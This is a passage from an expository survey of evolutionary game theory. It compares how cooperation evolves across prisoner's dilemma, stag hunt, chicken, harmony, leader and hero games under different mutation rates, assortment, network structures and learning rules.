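None of the 16 strategies randomises. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* considers all memory-one strategies and calls a strategy "robust" if selection favours no rare mutant in a population that uses it. When it plays against itself, a robust strategy that is not an equalizer must always cooperate, always defect, or swap roles every round. In the paper's simulations, populations were close to one of these three types more than 97% of the time.

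A strategy that swaps roles also needs the right response when both players have done the same thing. If T is above S, it is robust if its chance of cooperating is below

- 2(T - R)/(T - S) after mutual cooperation, and
- (S + T - 2P)/(T - S) after mutual defection.

In the example leader game, both limits are above 1, so every role-swapping strategy is robust. In the example chicken game, the first limit is 0.8. If a strategy cooperates more often than this after mutual cooperation, mutants can switch from alternation, which gives an average payoff of 0.9, to mutual cooperation, which gives 1.

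A population that uses a single role-holding strategy is not robust unless S equals T. If one role has a higher payoff, a mutant can refuse the worse role and keep the better one. The mixtures that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found do not contradict this, because they contain several strategies and were tested only against invasion by the other fixed-response strategies.

### Large populations with frequent mutation

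In these studies, mutation is rare, so a population usually settles before a new strategy appears. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) studies populations in which new strategies appear all the time.

In each generation, every individual chooses one random partner for an infinitely repeated game. Since others may also choose it, an individual plays two such games on average, and it adds up its average payoffs per round from them. Everyone then has an opportunity to change strategy. With probability μ, an individual adopts a random new strategy. Otherwise it picks a random role model and copies that individual's strategy with probability

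1 / [1 + exp(-β(π_R - π_F)/2)],

where π_R and π_F are the payoff totals of the role model and the individual. With Nowak's usual value of β = 10, an individual copies a role model whose total is 0.4 higher with a probability of 88%.

When a new strategy appears, each of its probabilities of cooperating is set to 0.0001 a third of the time, to 0.9999 a third of the time, and otherwise to a number drawn uniformly from the range between them. Nowak favored these extremes because the most successful strategies lie near them, and kept them just short of 0 and 1 to leave room for errors.

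The simulations covered 289 games, with S between -8 and 8 and T between -7 and 9. Nowak measured success as the average payoff relative to the best a pair can achieve through either mutual cooperation or alternation.

With 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.01%, populations remained at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 1%, populations with memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in all prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony games. Populations whose strategies used the last two rounds reached it in all 289 games, including the anti-coordination games.

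The stag hunt result differs most from that of the earlier study, where cooperation depended on which strategies came first. The results also cover harmony games that the earlier sample left out, such as the motorway game at (2, 0.5), where the population learns to alternate. The same happens in prisoner's dilemmas above the line S + T = 2R.

### The Hold-trap

With memory-one strategies, populations usually failed to reach the maximum payoff when both S and T were above R, as in the leader and hero games. Nowak calls the cause the "Hold-trap".

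One strategy cooperates with probability one-half after both players made the same move, and otherwise keeps its role. In the leader game at (1.5, 2), two players using it soon settle into different roles and keep them until an error makes them start again. Each has the better role about half the time, so both average 1.75, the highest average a pair can get. But a mutant can do better by always defecting after both players made the same move. Its partner then has to give way first, so the mutant gets nearly 2 per round and the partner about 1.5.

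Such mutants spread, and the population ends up with a strategy close to this extreme. In hero the better role is to cooperate, so the winning strategy cooperates after both players did the same thing. In both games, players who insist on the better role waste rounds when they meet each other. If S equals T, neither role is better, so there is no trap and the original role-holding strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

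The loss depends on how stubborn the players are. Two players in the leader game who give way only by mistake choose different actions in half of their rounds and average 0.88. With Nowak's lowest error rate, a 0.1% chance of giving way after mutual defection would raise their average to about 1.6. A population in which everyone gave way only by mistake could not be in equilibrium, because 0.88 is below the security level of 1.2. Nowak describes the winning strategies only as close to this extreme and does not show that they are equilibria.

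Players who swap roles would earn more among themselves, but they cannot invade. Against an opponent who always defects, a swapper cooperates in one round, defects in the next to swap roles, and ends up in mutual defection. If the swapper cooperates half the time after mutual defection, it averages only 0.5 in the leader game.

Swapping also starts at a disadvantage. Nowak compared role-holding and role-swapping strategies that both toss a coin after matching actions, and calculated their average payoffs against random memory-one strategies. Holding earns more by

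0.040 × [(S + T) - (R + P)],

because it leads to different actions in 59% of rounds, compared with 51% for swapping. In the leader game this gives 1.24 for holding and 1.14 for swapping. The difference is positive in every anti-coordination game, so a random starting population favours holding.

When Nowak started the simulations with role-swapping strategies, populations kept the maximum payoff in all games where alternation is best. Alternation is therefore stable in leader and hero, but populations with memory-one strategies do not reach it from a random start. They do reach it in chicken games above the line, where S is below R.

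Populations avoid the trap when strategies remember two rounds instead of one. According to Nowak, many memory-two strategies that hold or swap roles are both stable and efficient, and evolving populations always reach one of them. Unless S equals T, the populations end up swapping roles every round.

### Why rare mutation favours defection

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) explained the effect of mutation using a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.7, in a population of 100 with three strategies: unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation and generous tit-for-tat, which forgives 10% of defections by cooperating in the next round.

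When mutation is rare, the population cycles. Generous tit-for-tat players sometimes replace defectors. Once no defectors are left, generous players and unconditional cooperators behave identically. Both earn 0.3 per round, and chance alone determines their shares. A new defector earns 0.1 from a generous player and 1 from an unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators exceed 22% of the population, the defector earns more than 0.3 on average and can spread.

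Frequent mutation interferes with this cycle in two places. It keeps adding generous players to a population of defectors, so the generous players are more likely to become numerous enough to spread. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population. An unconditional cooperator loses 0.7 per round to each defector, while a generous player loses 0.07, so selection now works against the unconditional cooperators and this protects cooperation from a larger invasion.

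Players cooperated about 90% of the time at mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, but almost everyone defected at rates of 0.4% and below. Too much mutation also reduces cooperation, because it replaces successful strategies with random ones. To test their explanation, Tkadlec and colleagues replaced unconditional cooperators with a second copy of unconditional defectors. Cooperation then remained high at all low mutation rates, even though the mutations now produced more defectors.

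The effect of mutation on how long cooperation lasts depends on population size. Nowak studied a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.95, which corresponds to T = 20 with R = 1 and P = 0. Under rare mutation, defection lasted for about 80,000 generations at a time in a population of 1,000 and 270,000 in a population of 100. A mutation rate of about 0.5% shortened these periods to a few hundred generations. More mutation only shortened periods of cooperation in the population of 100, but in the population of 1,000, a rate of about 0.03% lengthened them to about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as under rare mutation.

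Nowak's explanation is that a large population can contain a diverse community of reciprocators, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a small population, the same mutations upset cooperation before selection can correct them. The closer the cost is to the benefit, the larger the population must be to sustain cooperation. At c = 0.99, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500 but reached 91% in a population of 100,000. The highest cost at which the tested populations sustained high cooperation was 0.997.

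In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024), Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe studied populations of 100 players with rare mutation. When players compared their average payoffs, the cooperation rate was 52% with b = 3 and c = 1, and 98% with b = 10. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma at (-0.5, 1.5), where Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that win-stay, lose-shift always took over. Glynatsi and colleagues allowed only reactive strategies, which do not include win-stay, lose-shift.

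When individuals compared only the payoff from their last round, cooperation fell to 37% and 51%, because a defector who has just exploited someone looks successful. Nowak's individuals also know little about how others do, but they avoid this problem because they compare long-run average payoffs, each from at least one whole repeated game. Increasing the number of chosen partners from 1 to 100 barely changed the results.

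### How far do the two large studies agree?

| | Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues | Nowak |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 16 memory-one strategies with fixed responses | Memory-one or memory-two strategies, including random responses |
| Error rate | 1% | At least 0.01% |
| New strategies | One at a time, after the population settles | About ten per generation with 1,000 players and 1% mutation |
| Payoffs compared | Averages against the whole population | Totals from about two repeated games |
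| Range of S | -1.5 to 1.75 | -8 to 8 |
| Range of T | -0.75 to 2.5 | -7 to 9 |

Both studies used populations of 1,000, so size alone does not explain why Nowak found more cooperation. Frequent mutation does not fully explain it either. When Nowak allowed only the 16 extreme memory-one strategies, populations fell short of the maximum in most games, even with 1% mutation. Reaching the maximum requires either responses between the extremes, such as forgiving some defections, or a second round of memory. With only the 65,536 extreme memory-two strategies, populations reached the maximum in every game.

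In all the studies, populations often get stuck holding roles in leader and hero games, and mutual cooperation is common in harmony games below the line S + T = 2R. The results differ for stag hunts and high-temptation prisoner's dilemmas, where Nowak's more frequent mutation and wider choice of strategies help populations escape defection.

Nowak's results hold for a wide range of mutation rates and selection strengths, and when each round has a 0.1% chance of being the last. They are more sensitive to how new strategies arise, as many games did not reach the maximum payoff without the bias towards extreme strategies. Error rates of about 1%, the rate in the earlier study, also lowered payoffs in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas.

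Another objection is that real mutants may resemble their parents, and people may adjust a strategy slightly instead of choosing a new one. Nowak acknowledges two earlier studies in which such restricted mutations led to less cooperation. The model therefore shows that evolution can reach the best outcome in every class, but only if individuals often try very different strategies.

### When the payoffs evolve as well

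All of these models keep the game fixed. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, mutations can also change the payoffs. The population starts with a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, and mutations that raise the benefit also raise the cost, according to b = 1.25c + 1.75.

Cooperators initially gain from larger benefits and costs because b - c rises, but the temptation to defect rises faster. When b reaches 4.67 and c reaches 2.33, mutual cooperation yields 2.33 instead of 2. But rescaled T has also risen, from 1.5 to 2, the point at which unconditional defectors can invade win-stay, lose-shift. As payoffs continue to evolve, defection takes over, and the average payoff often falls even though mutual cooperation would yield more than before.

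These populations had only 100 members and mutation was rare, and both conditions hinder reciprocity. Larger populations with more frequent mutation might keep cooperating for longer.

In another version, mutations can also let a player who cooperates with a defector recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation still collapses at first, but the few remaining cooperators then gain from recovering more, which raises S. Once S exceeds P, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken. The recovered share keeps rising until S equals R, and most of the population ends up taking turns.

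## What changes when individuals mostly meet their own kind or their neighbours?

When individuals meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator. If relatives live close together or people choose whom they interact with, each type tends to meet its own kind. Cooperators then receive more of the benefits of cooperation, and the population can evolve as if it were playing a different class of game.

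### Meeting one's own kind

Suppose each individual meets someone with its own strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 - r)x and a defector's partner with probability (1 - r)x. The difference between these probabilities is r, the assortment. *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (Sobkowicz, 2003) takes this measure from the economist Theodore Bergstrom.

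With R = 1 and P = 0, the average payoffs are

- for a cooperator: r + (1 - r)[x + (1 - x)S] = x + (1 - x)[r + (1 - r)S]
- for a defector: x(1 - r)T.

Strangers would earn exactly these payoffs in a game with the same R and P but with

S' = r + (1 - r)S and T' = (1 - r)T.

As assortment r rises from 0 to 1, a game moves in a straight line across the plane of games to the point (1, 0). That point lies in the harmony quadrant, so enough assortment turns any game into a harmony game. If T is above 1, rare defectors die out once r exceeds (T - 1)/T. If S is below 0, rare cooperators spread once r exceeds -S/(1 - S).

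| Game | (S, T) | Rare defectors die out | Rare cooperators spread | Effect of rising assortment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (-1, 1.4) | r above 0.29 | r above 0.5 | Stag hunt, then harmony |
| Stag hunt | (-1, 0.5) | Always | r above 0.5 | Harmony |
| Chicken | (0.4, 1.4) | r above 0.29 | Always | Harmony |
| Harmony | (0.4, 0.5) | Always | Always | No change of class |
| Leader | (1.5, 2) | r above 0.5 | Always | Harmony |
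| Hero | (2, 1.5) | r above 0.33 | Always | Harmony |

Assortment also helps cooperation when it is too weak to change a game's class. In the stag hunt, the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread falls from 67% among strangers to 50% at r = 0.2 and 22% at r = 0.4. In chicken, an assortment of 0.1 raises the stable share of cooperators from 50% to 64%. Cooperation needs more assortment to spread in the prisoner's dilemma. At r = 0.3 the game has become a stag hunt, but cooperation spreads only if more than 95% of individuals cooperate at the start. At r = 0.4 this threshold is 56%.

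The payoffs in any particular meeting stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting still earns more against any given partner. Cooperators do better on average only because they are more likely to meet other cooperators.

#### Hamilton's rule

As r rises, a prisoner's dilemma can become either a stag hunt or chicken before it becomes a harmony game. If S + T is below 1, as in the example, T' falls below 1 first and the game becomes a stag hunt. If S + T is above 1, S' rises above 0 first and the game becomes chicken. With S = -0.2 and T = 2.6, the game becomes chicken at r = 0.17 and harmony at r = 0.62.

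In the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, S + T is exactly 1. Both changes then happen at the same point, and the prisoner's dilemma turns directly into a harmony game when

r > c/b.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain sacrifices for relatives, with r measuring genetic relatedness. Requejo-Martínez explains that George Price's 1970 equation led to a broader reading, in which altruism can spread if enough of the benefits that altruists provide go to other altruists, whether or not they are related. A single ratio is enough only because a donation game is additive. The six example games are not additive, so cooperators can need different amounts of assortment to resist defectors and to invade them.

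#### When assortment lowers payoffs

In chicken, assortment raises the average payoff from 0.7 among strangers to 1 at r = 0.29, where everyone cooperates. In leader, it lowers the average from 1.2 to 1 at r = 0.5, although the share of cooperators rises from 60% to 100%. It also lowers the average in hero from 1.2 to 1. In leader and hero, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than any other pair, and assortment makes such pairs rarer, unlike roles such as owner and intruder.

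### Neighbours are also rivals

Networks are one source of assortment. Each individual has a fixed place and plays only with its neighbours. If offspring stay close to their parents, or people copy those around them, neighbours tend to use the same strategy.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, calculated how much assortment this produces on a large random network where everyone has k neighbours and payoffs only slightly influence reproduction. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a neighbour of a cooperator cooperates with probability [(k - 2)x + 1]/(k - 1), and a neighbour of a defector with probability (k - 2)x/(k - 1). The assortment is the difference between these probabilities, 1/(k - 1), which is one-seventh with eight neighbours.

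The population doesn't evolve as this assortment alone would imply, because neighbours also compete with one another for places. Ohtsuki and Nowak compared three update rules:

- Birth-death: an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Death-birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness.
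- Imitation: a random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again in proportion to fitness.

Under each rule, the population follows the ordinary replicator equation for a game with S + h in place of S and T - h in place of T. The correction h is

- birth-death: (1 + S - T) / (k - 2)
- death-birth: (k + 1 + S - T) / [(k + 1)(k - 2)]
- imitation: (k + 3 + 3S - 3T) / [(k + 3)(k - 2)].

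(*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* prints the last two formulas with their names exchanged.)

Under the birth-death rule, the individuals that benefit from a cooperator's help are the same ones whose offspring may replace it. Under the death-birth rule, the rivals for an empty place are all neighbours of that place, but on a large random network they are rarely neighbours of each other. Less of the help then goes to direct rivals. With eight neighbours, the formulas give these results for the example games:

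| Game | Strangers | Assortment of 1/7 alone | Birth-death | Imitation | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: final share of cooperators | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stag hunt: share needed for cooperation to spread | 67% | 56% | 72% | 60% | 57% |
| Chicken: stable share | 50% | 71% | 50% | 65% | 69% |
| Leader: stable share | 60% | 67% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Hero: stable share | 80% | 87% | 90% | 88% | 87% |

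The birth-death correction is positive exactly when R + S is greater than T + P, which in a coordination game is the condition for cooperation to be risk dominant. Defection is risk dominant in the example stag hunt, so the correction is negative and makes cooperation harder to reach. In the example chicken game the two sums are equal, so the network has no effect. In a prisoner's dilemma the correction is always negative.

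For a donation game, the formulas imply that assortment alone would favour cooperation if b/c exceeded k - 1. The threshold is k under the death-birth rule and k + 2 under the imitation rule, while no ratio is high enough under the birth-death rule. With four neighbours (k = 4), a cooperator who gives up 1 must therefore provide a benefit of more than 4 under the death-birth rule and more than 6 under the imitation rule.

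The choice of rule can also determine the class of game. *Natural Selection between Two Games and Replicator Dynamics on Graphs* (2024) examines a prisoner's dilemma from Ohtsuki and Nowak with payoffs R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1. With three neighbours, the death-birth rule raises S to 2 and lowers T to 6, producing a chicken game in which half the population cooperates. The birth-death rule changes S to -4 and T to 12, which makes cooperation even less rewarding. The imitation rule leaves the payoffs unchanged.

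*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* uses the same equation to derive a test of evolutionary stability on networks. A strategy can resist a small invasion if it passes the usual test with the corrected payoffs. In the example chicken game with three neighbours and death-birth updating, T falls from 1.4 to 0.65, so universal cooperation becomes stable.

These results are approximations that assume weak selection and a network with no short loops. The no-loop assumption works well for large random networks but not for lattices, where an individual's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

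### Cooperation on lattices

Interest in spatial games grew after Martin Nowak and Robert May published *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* in 1992. In their model, each player on a square lattice copied the most successful player in the neighbourhood, a rule known as unconditional imitation. Cooperators survived in clusters even though the game was a prisoner's dilemma, with S close to P and T between 1 and 2. Many researchers concluded that spatial structure helps cooperation in general.

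In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found a counterexample in chicken. They also used a square lattice, and varied T from 1 to 2 with S = 2 - T. Among strangers, the share of cooperators in these games equals S. On the lattice, their share was higher only when T was low, up to about 1.15 in the simulations that *Evolutionary game theory* reports, and lower for all higher values. This was surprising because chicken is the easier game for cooperators among strangers.

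*Evolutionary game theory* shows that the update rule explains the apparent contradiction. Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, a version of the copying process behind the replicator equation in which players look only at their neighbours. With unconditional imitation, the lattice raises cooperation in the same chicken games until T reaches about 1.7. Hauert and Doebeli attributed the difference to the payoffs of chicken, which hinder the growth of clusters, but Nowak and May's games lay almost on the border between the two classes, where neither payoffs nor equilibria change suddenly.

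To map the effect on every class, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez simulated 1,681 games for *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, with S from -1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Each population had 10,000 members, half of them cooperators at the start, and ran for 10,000 rounds. They repeated each simulation 100 times. They later added a rule under which players choose the best reply to their neighbours' last actions, in Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*. The table compares lattices of eight neighbours with a population of strangers:

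| Update rule | Harmony | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | No effect | Much more cooperation | Somewhat less | Almost no effect |
| Copying in proportion to payoff | No effect | Slightly more | Very little effect | Very little effect |
| Unconditional imitation | No effect | Almost full cooperation | More in most games | More, mainly near the border with chicken |
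| Best reply | No effect | Almost no effect | Same average | No effect |

Imitation on a lattice therefore helps cooperation most reliably in the stag hunt. In the game at (-0.65, 0.65), for example, cooperation spreads among strangers only if more than 65% of them cooperate. On the lattice, cooperators took over when they started at 50% of the population under the replicator rule, and at one-third under unconditional imitation.

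Having few neighbours does not by itself produce most of this effect. On lattices where each player has four neighbours, none of those neighbours are linked to each other, and the results resembled those on random networks. The large differences appeared with six and eight neighbours, where about 40% of the pairs of neighbours are linked. Adding a few long-distance links left the final share of cooperators almost unchanged, but the population reached it sooner. Updating players one at a time instead of all at once also made little difference, except in some chicken games with unconditional imitation.

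Morita (2015), in *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient*, also says it is misleading to claim that lattices enhance cooperation in general. By contrast, *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* found more cooperation on networks than among strangers in a donation game, a snowdrift game and a coordination game, and treats Hauert and Doebeli's result as limited in scope.

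### Why clusters help in stag hunts and not in chicken

On a lattice where every player has eight neighbours, a lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators in the example stag hunt earns 8 × 0.5 = 4. Each cooperator next to it has seven cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and earns 7 - 1 = 6. The defector therefore has a reason to switch to cooperation, which closes the gap in the cluster.

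In the example chicken game, the lone defector earns 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 and the cooperators next to it earn 7.4, so the gap widens. A lone cooperator among defectors also earns more than its neighbours, 3.2 to their 1.4. Each type does better where it is locally rare, which breaks up clusters of either type.

The same difference explains the effect on the whole population. When a stag hunt starts with cooperators and defectors placed at random, some areas have more cooperators than the threshold by chance, even if the population as a whole has fewer, and these areas grow. When a defector at the edge of such an area copies a cooperator, it is often already next to that cooperator's other cooperating neighbours, so it starts with many cooperators around it.

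In chicken, cooperation stops growing in an area once the local share of cooperators reaches q\*. Cooperators are concentrated in some areas, so others have fewer of them and the overall share ends up below q\*.

The assortment formula predicts the opposite for chicken because it assumes that defectors everywhere have fewer cooperating partners than cooperators do. On a lattice, defectors beside a cluster of cooperators also have many cooperating neighbours. These are the defectors whose payoffs the cooperators see and whose behaviour they may copy.

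Weak selection changes this result. When Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez reduced the influence of payoffs on copying, the lattice's effect became smaller and more similar across stag hunts and chicken games. Ohtsuki and Nowak's corrections are also similar across the two games, because they depend on S and T only through S - T. When players update by comparing themselves with one other player, the correction is the same as for birth-death updating. It predicts that networks help cooperation in Hauert and Doebeli's games up to T = 1.5. In simulations with strong selection, the limit was much lower, at about 1.15.

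### Copying a neighbour or choosing the best reply

Different update rules can give opposite results for the same players in the same positions. Suppose a straight line divides a lattice into cooperators on one side and defectors on the other, all playing the example stag hunt. A cooperator at the edge has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours and earns 5 - 3 = 2. A defector at the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 1.5.

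With unconditional imitation, the defectors at the edge switch because the cooperators next to them earn more. The cooperators at the edge keep cooperating because the cooperators behind them earn 8. Cooperation therefore advances by one row each round. But a cooperator at the edge would have earned 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 by defecting, which is more than it earns by cooperating. If players choose the best reply, the cooperators at the edge switch and the cluster shrinks.

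Under unconditional imitation with eight neighbours, a straight edge of cooperators advances if T - S is below 5/3. The example stag hunt meets this condition, with T - S = 1.5, but the example prisoner's dilemma, with 2.4, does not. Two rows of three cooperators are enough to start the advance, so the initial share of cooperators hardly matters under this rule.

When players choose best replies, the outcome depends on the shape of the edge between cooperators and defectors. A straight edge may stay still, but at a corner where a player has four neighbours of each type, cooperation advances exactly when it is risk dominant. The same process spreads risk-dominant actions around a ring. When Roca and colleagues started with one-third cooperators on a 100 by 100 lattice, cooperation could take over in the game at (-0.6, 0.2), where randomly matched players would need to start with 43% cooperators.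 When the starting share was two-thirds, lattices reduced cooperation in games where defection is risk dominant.

Apart from this dependence on the starting share, the best-reply rule gave nearly the same results on lattices, random networks and networks with highly connected members. Roca and colleagues infer that networks may affect economic decision-makers less than one would expect from models of imitation. Best reply also explains why the results of Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues seemed to contradict Hauert and Doebeli's. Sysi-Aho's team had changed only the update rule, and found more cooperation than among strangers at high T and less at low T.

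### Networks with highly connected members

Everyone on a lattice has the same number of neighbours, but in many real networks a few individuals have far more contacts than the rest. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) simulated such populations with 10,000 players, who had four neighbours on average. Players added up their payoffs from all their neighbours and changed strategy by the replicator rule. Half of the players cooperated at the start.

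The most unequal networks were scale-free, meaning that the number of individuals with k links falls as a power of k. In one version the links were otherwise random. The other version was built by adding individuals one at a time and linking them preferentially to those who already had many links, and its most connected individuals were also connected to each other.

| Game | Random scale-free network | Scale-free network with linked hubs |
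|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Cooperators dominate at every T tested | Defectors disappear |
| Stag hunt | Cooperators survive even in some games where defection is risk dominant | Cooperators eliminate defectors in games where the two had coexisted |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperators and defectors coexist in more games | Cooperators survive at lower values of S |

A negative S remained a greater obstacle to cooperation than a T above 1. Even moderate differences in the number of neighbours increased cooperation in all three classes.

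In the example chicken game, a highly connected member, or hub, can help cooperation spread. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. It earns 35 whether it cooperates or defects, while a neighbour with four links earns at most 5.6, so the neighbours tend to copy the hub. If they all do, a defecting hub's payoff falls to 0 and it loses its influence, while a cooperating hub's payoff rises to 50. A cooperating hub earns 20 even when all its neighbours defect, so they can start to copy it. In the example stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma, such a hub would lose 50.

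*Evolutionary game theory* finds that hubs help cooperation most reliably in chicken, including under other imitation rules. In stag hunts, hubs reduce cooperation if players use unconditional imitation. When players use best-reply rules, hubs have almost no effect in any class of game.

The advantage of hubs also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the best replies in chicken unchanged, but the hub with 25 cooperating neighbours now earns -15. A neighbour with four links never earns less than -4, so it no longer has reason to copy the hub. Such a shift leaves the update rule unaffected only if everyone has the same number of neighbours, though Santos and colleagues describe their rule as unaffected. Setting P to 0 is therefore a substantive assumption on these networks, and the results of Santos and colleagues apply to situations where each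 additional contact tends to benefit an individual.

*From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) examined how the share of cooperators changes over time when each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the population behaved as if it were playing an anti-coordination game, with cooperators and defectors coexisting. On networks with hubs, it behaved as if it were playing a coordination game. The class of game inferred from the population's behaviour can therefore differ from the one its members play.

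*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) extends the comparison of game classes to more complex strategies. It combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search in repeated harmony, stag hunt, chicken and prisoner's dilemma games to find which properties of cooperative strategies depend on the class of game. It attributes the success of cooperation on scale-free networks to the disproportionate influence of hubs, which can sustain clusters of cooperators even when the pressure to defect is high.

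## Do the classes still differ when individuals learn by trial and error?

Most of the models so far let individuals copy someone who earns more. Two people who interact only with each other can copy only their partner, which can lead them to defect even when cooperation is dominant. In the example harmony game, a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0.4 and the defector earns 0.5. Suppose that when they compare earnings, the lower earner copies the higher earner 62% of the time and the higher earner copies the lower earner 38% of the time, and that either player very occasionally acts at random. The pair then spends 62% of its time in mutual defection.

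Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, call learning rules "extrinsic" if players look at what others earn, and "intrinsic" if they look at what they themselves could earn. They study games in which defectors earn more than the cooperators around them, and prove that extrinsic rules put a ceiling on the rate of cooperation. They also show that cooperation can exceed this ceiling under intrinsic rules in a public goods game where some players contribute more than others.

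### Comparing with the action not taken

One intrinsic rule is introspection dynamics. At each step, one of the two players, chosen at random, compares the current payoff π with the payoff π' that the other action would have earned against the same action of the partner. The player then switches with probability

1 / [1 + exp(-β(π' - π))],

where β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 this is a coin toss, and at very high β the player always takes the better action. At β = 5, a player switches 88% of the time if the other action would earn 0.4 more, and 12% of the time if it would earn 0.4 less.

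The long-run result follows from comparing outcomes that differ in one player's action. When the partner cooperates, a player moves from cooperation to defection exp(β(T - R)) times as readily as back. If both players have the same sensitivity, moves in the two directions balance in the long run, so the pair spends exp(β(R - T)) times as long in mutual cooperation as in the outcome where only this player defects. The same reasoning applies when the partner defects. As Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, show, the times spent in the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD are therefore proportional to

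exp(β(R - T)), 1, 1 and exp(β(P - S)).

The two differences from the two-sign test are again all that matters. With β = 5, the example games give:

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Stag hunt | 7% | 1% | 91% | 0.07 |
| Chicken | 6% | 88% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Harmony | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.91 |
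| Leader | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.75 |
| Hero | 4% | 96% | 0% | 1.72 |

In chicken, leader and hero, two learners earn more than strangers do in the stable mixture (0.7, 1.2 and 1.2), because they settle into different roles, as two separate populations would. How long the roles last depends on the payoffs. On average, one of the players slips from its role after about eight steps in chicken and about 280 in leader.

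In the stag hunt, the learners mostly defect because defection is risk dominant. Less sensitive learners would do better, with both cooperating 26% of the time at β = 1. In the milder stag hunt at (-0.2, 0.5), where cooperation is risk dominant, learners with β = 5 both cooperate 72% of the time.

In additive games such as the donation game, the partner's behaviour does not affect what a player learns. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) shows that this remains true when players sometimes pick an action at random. In the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, rescaled so that R = 1, a learner with β = 5 cooperates 7.6% of the time. Adding a 1% chance at each step of picking either action at random raises this to 8.4%.

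### When sensitivity itself evolves

Couto and colleagues let sensitivity to payoffs evolve to test whether more sensitive learners earn more, as one might expect. Individuals learn by introspection with each partner they meet. Those with higher average payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their parent's sensitivity with occasional small changes. The population starts with a sensitivity of 0.

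In most prisoner's dilemmas, including the example game, sensitivity rises without limit. The more sensitive of two learners defects more often and earns more. As everyone becomes more sensitive, mutual defection spreads and the average payoff falls.

Chicken can work the other way. These are the average payoffs of a learner in the game at (0.1, 1.5):

| | Partner has β = 5 | Partner has β = 15 |
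|---|---|---|
| Learner has β = 5 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Learner has β = 15 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The noisier learner earns more against either partner. When both players defect, the sensitive one switches to cooperation in 82% of its revisions and the noisy one in 62%, so the sensitive one usually cooperates first. The noisy learner ends up as the lone defector 54% of the time and as the lone cooperator 30% of the time. But two sensitive learners would earn more than two noisy ones, so the four payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Couto and colleagues found that sensitivity rises to 5.58 in this game and stays there.

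They found a finite end point in all anti-coordination games where the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T - R, is larger than the gain from cooperating with a defector, S - P. They also found one in hero games, where noise helps a player keep the better role of lone cooperator. The example leader game belongs to neither group. The example chicken game lies on the border because both gains are 0.4. Two learners in it earn equal payoffs whatever their sensitivities, and both earn more if either becomes more sensitive, so sensitivity keeps rising.

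In stag hunts where defection is risk dominant, the population can split into very noisy learners and very sensitive ones. By the same calculation, the population in the example game splits when sensitivity (β) reaches about 2.3. Two learners with β = 10 nearly always defect and earn about 0.01 each, while two who choose between cooperation and defection with equal probability earn 0.125 each. If one chooses this way and the other has β = 10, the second follows the first in and out of cooperation, and both earn about 0.31. Each does better by learning differently from its partner, so the choice of sensitivity is an anti-coordination game. Where cooperation is risk dominant, the population does not split, and rising sensitivity leads to more mutual cooperation.

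Sensitivity rises without limit in the example harmony game, but in a small group of harmony games it can stop at a finite value, even though the best action for each player is also the best for both. In the game at (0.5, 0.98), for example, two learners with β = 15 average 0.845 and two with β = 5 average 0.811, but when a learner with β = 5 plays one with β = 15, the first earns 0.853 and the second only 0.806. Cooperating with a cooperator yields just 0.02 more than defecting, while cooperating with a defector yields 0.5 more. A noisy learner's defections therefore reduce its own payoff only slightly and give a sensitive partner a strong reason to cooperate. These games also have a second threshold, and if sensitivity starts above it, it rises without limit, as one would expect in a harmony game.

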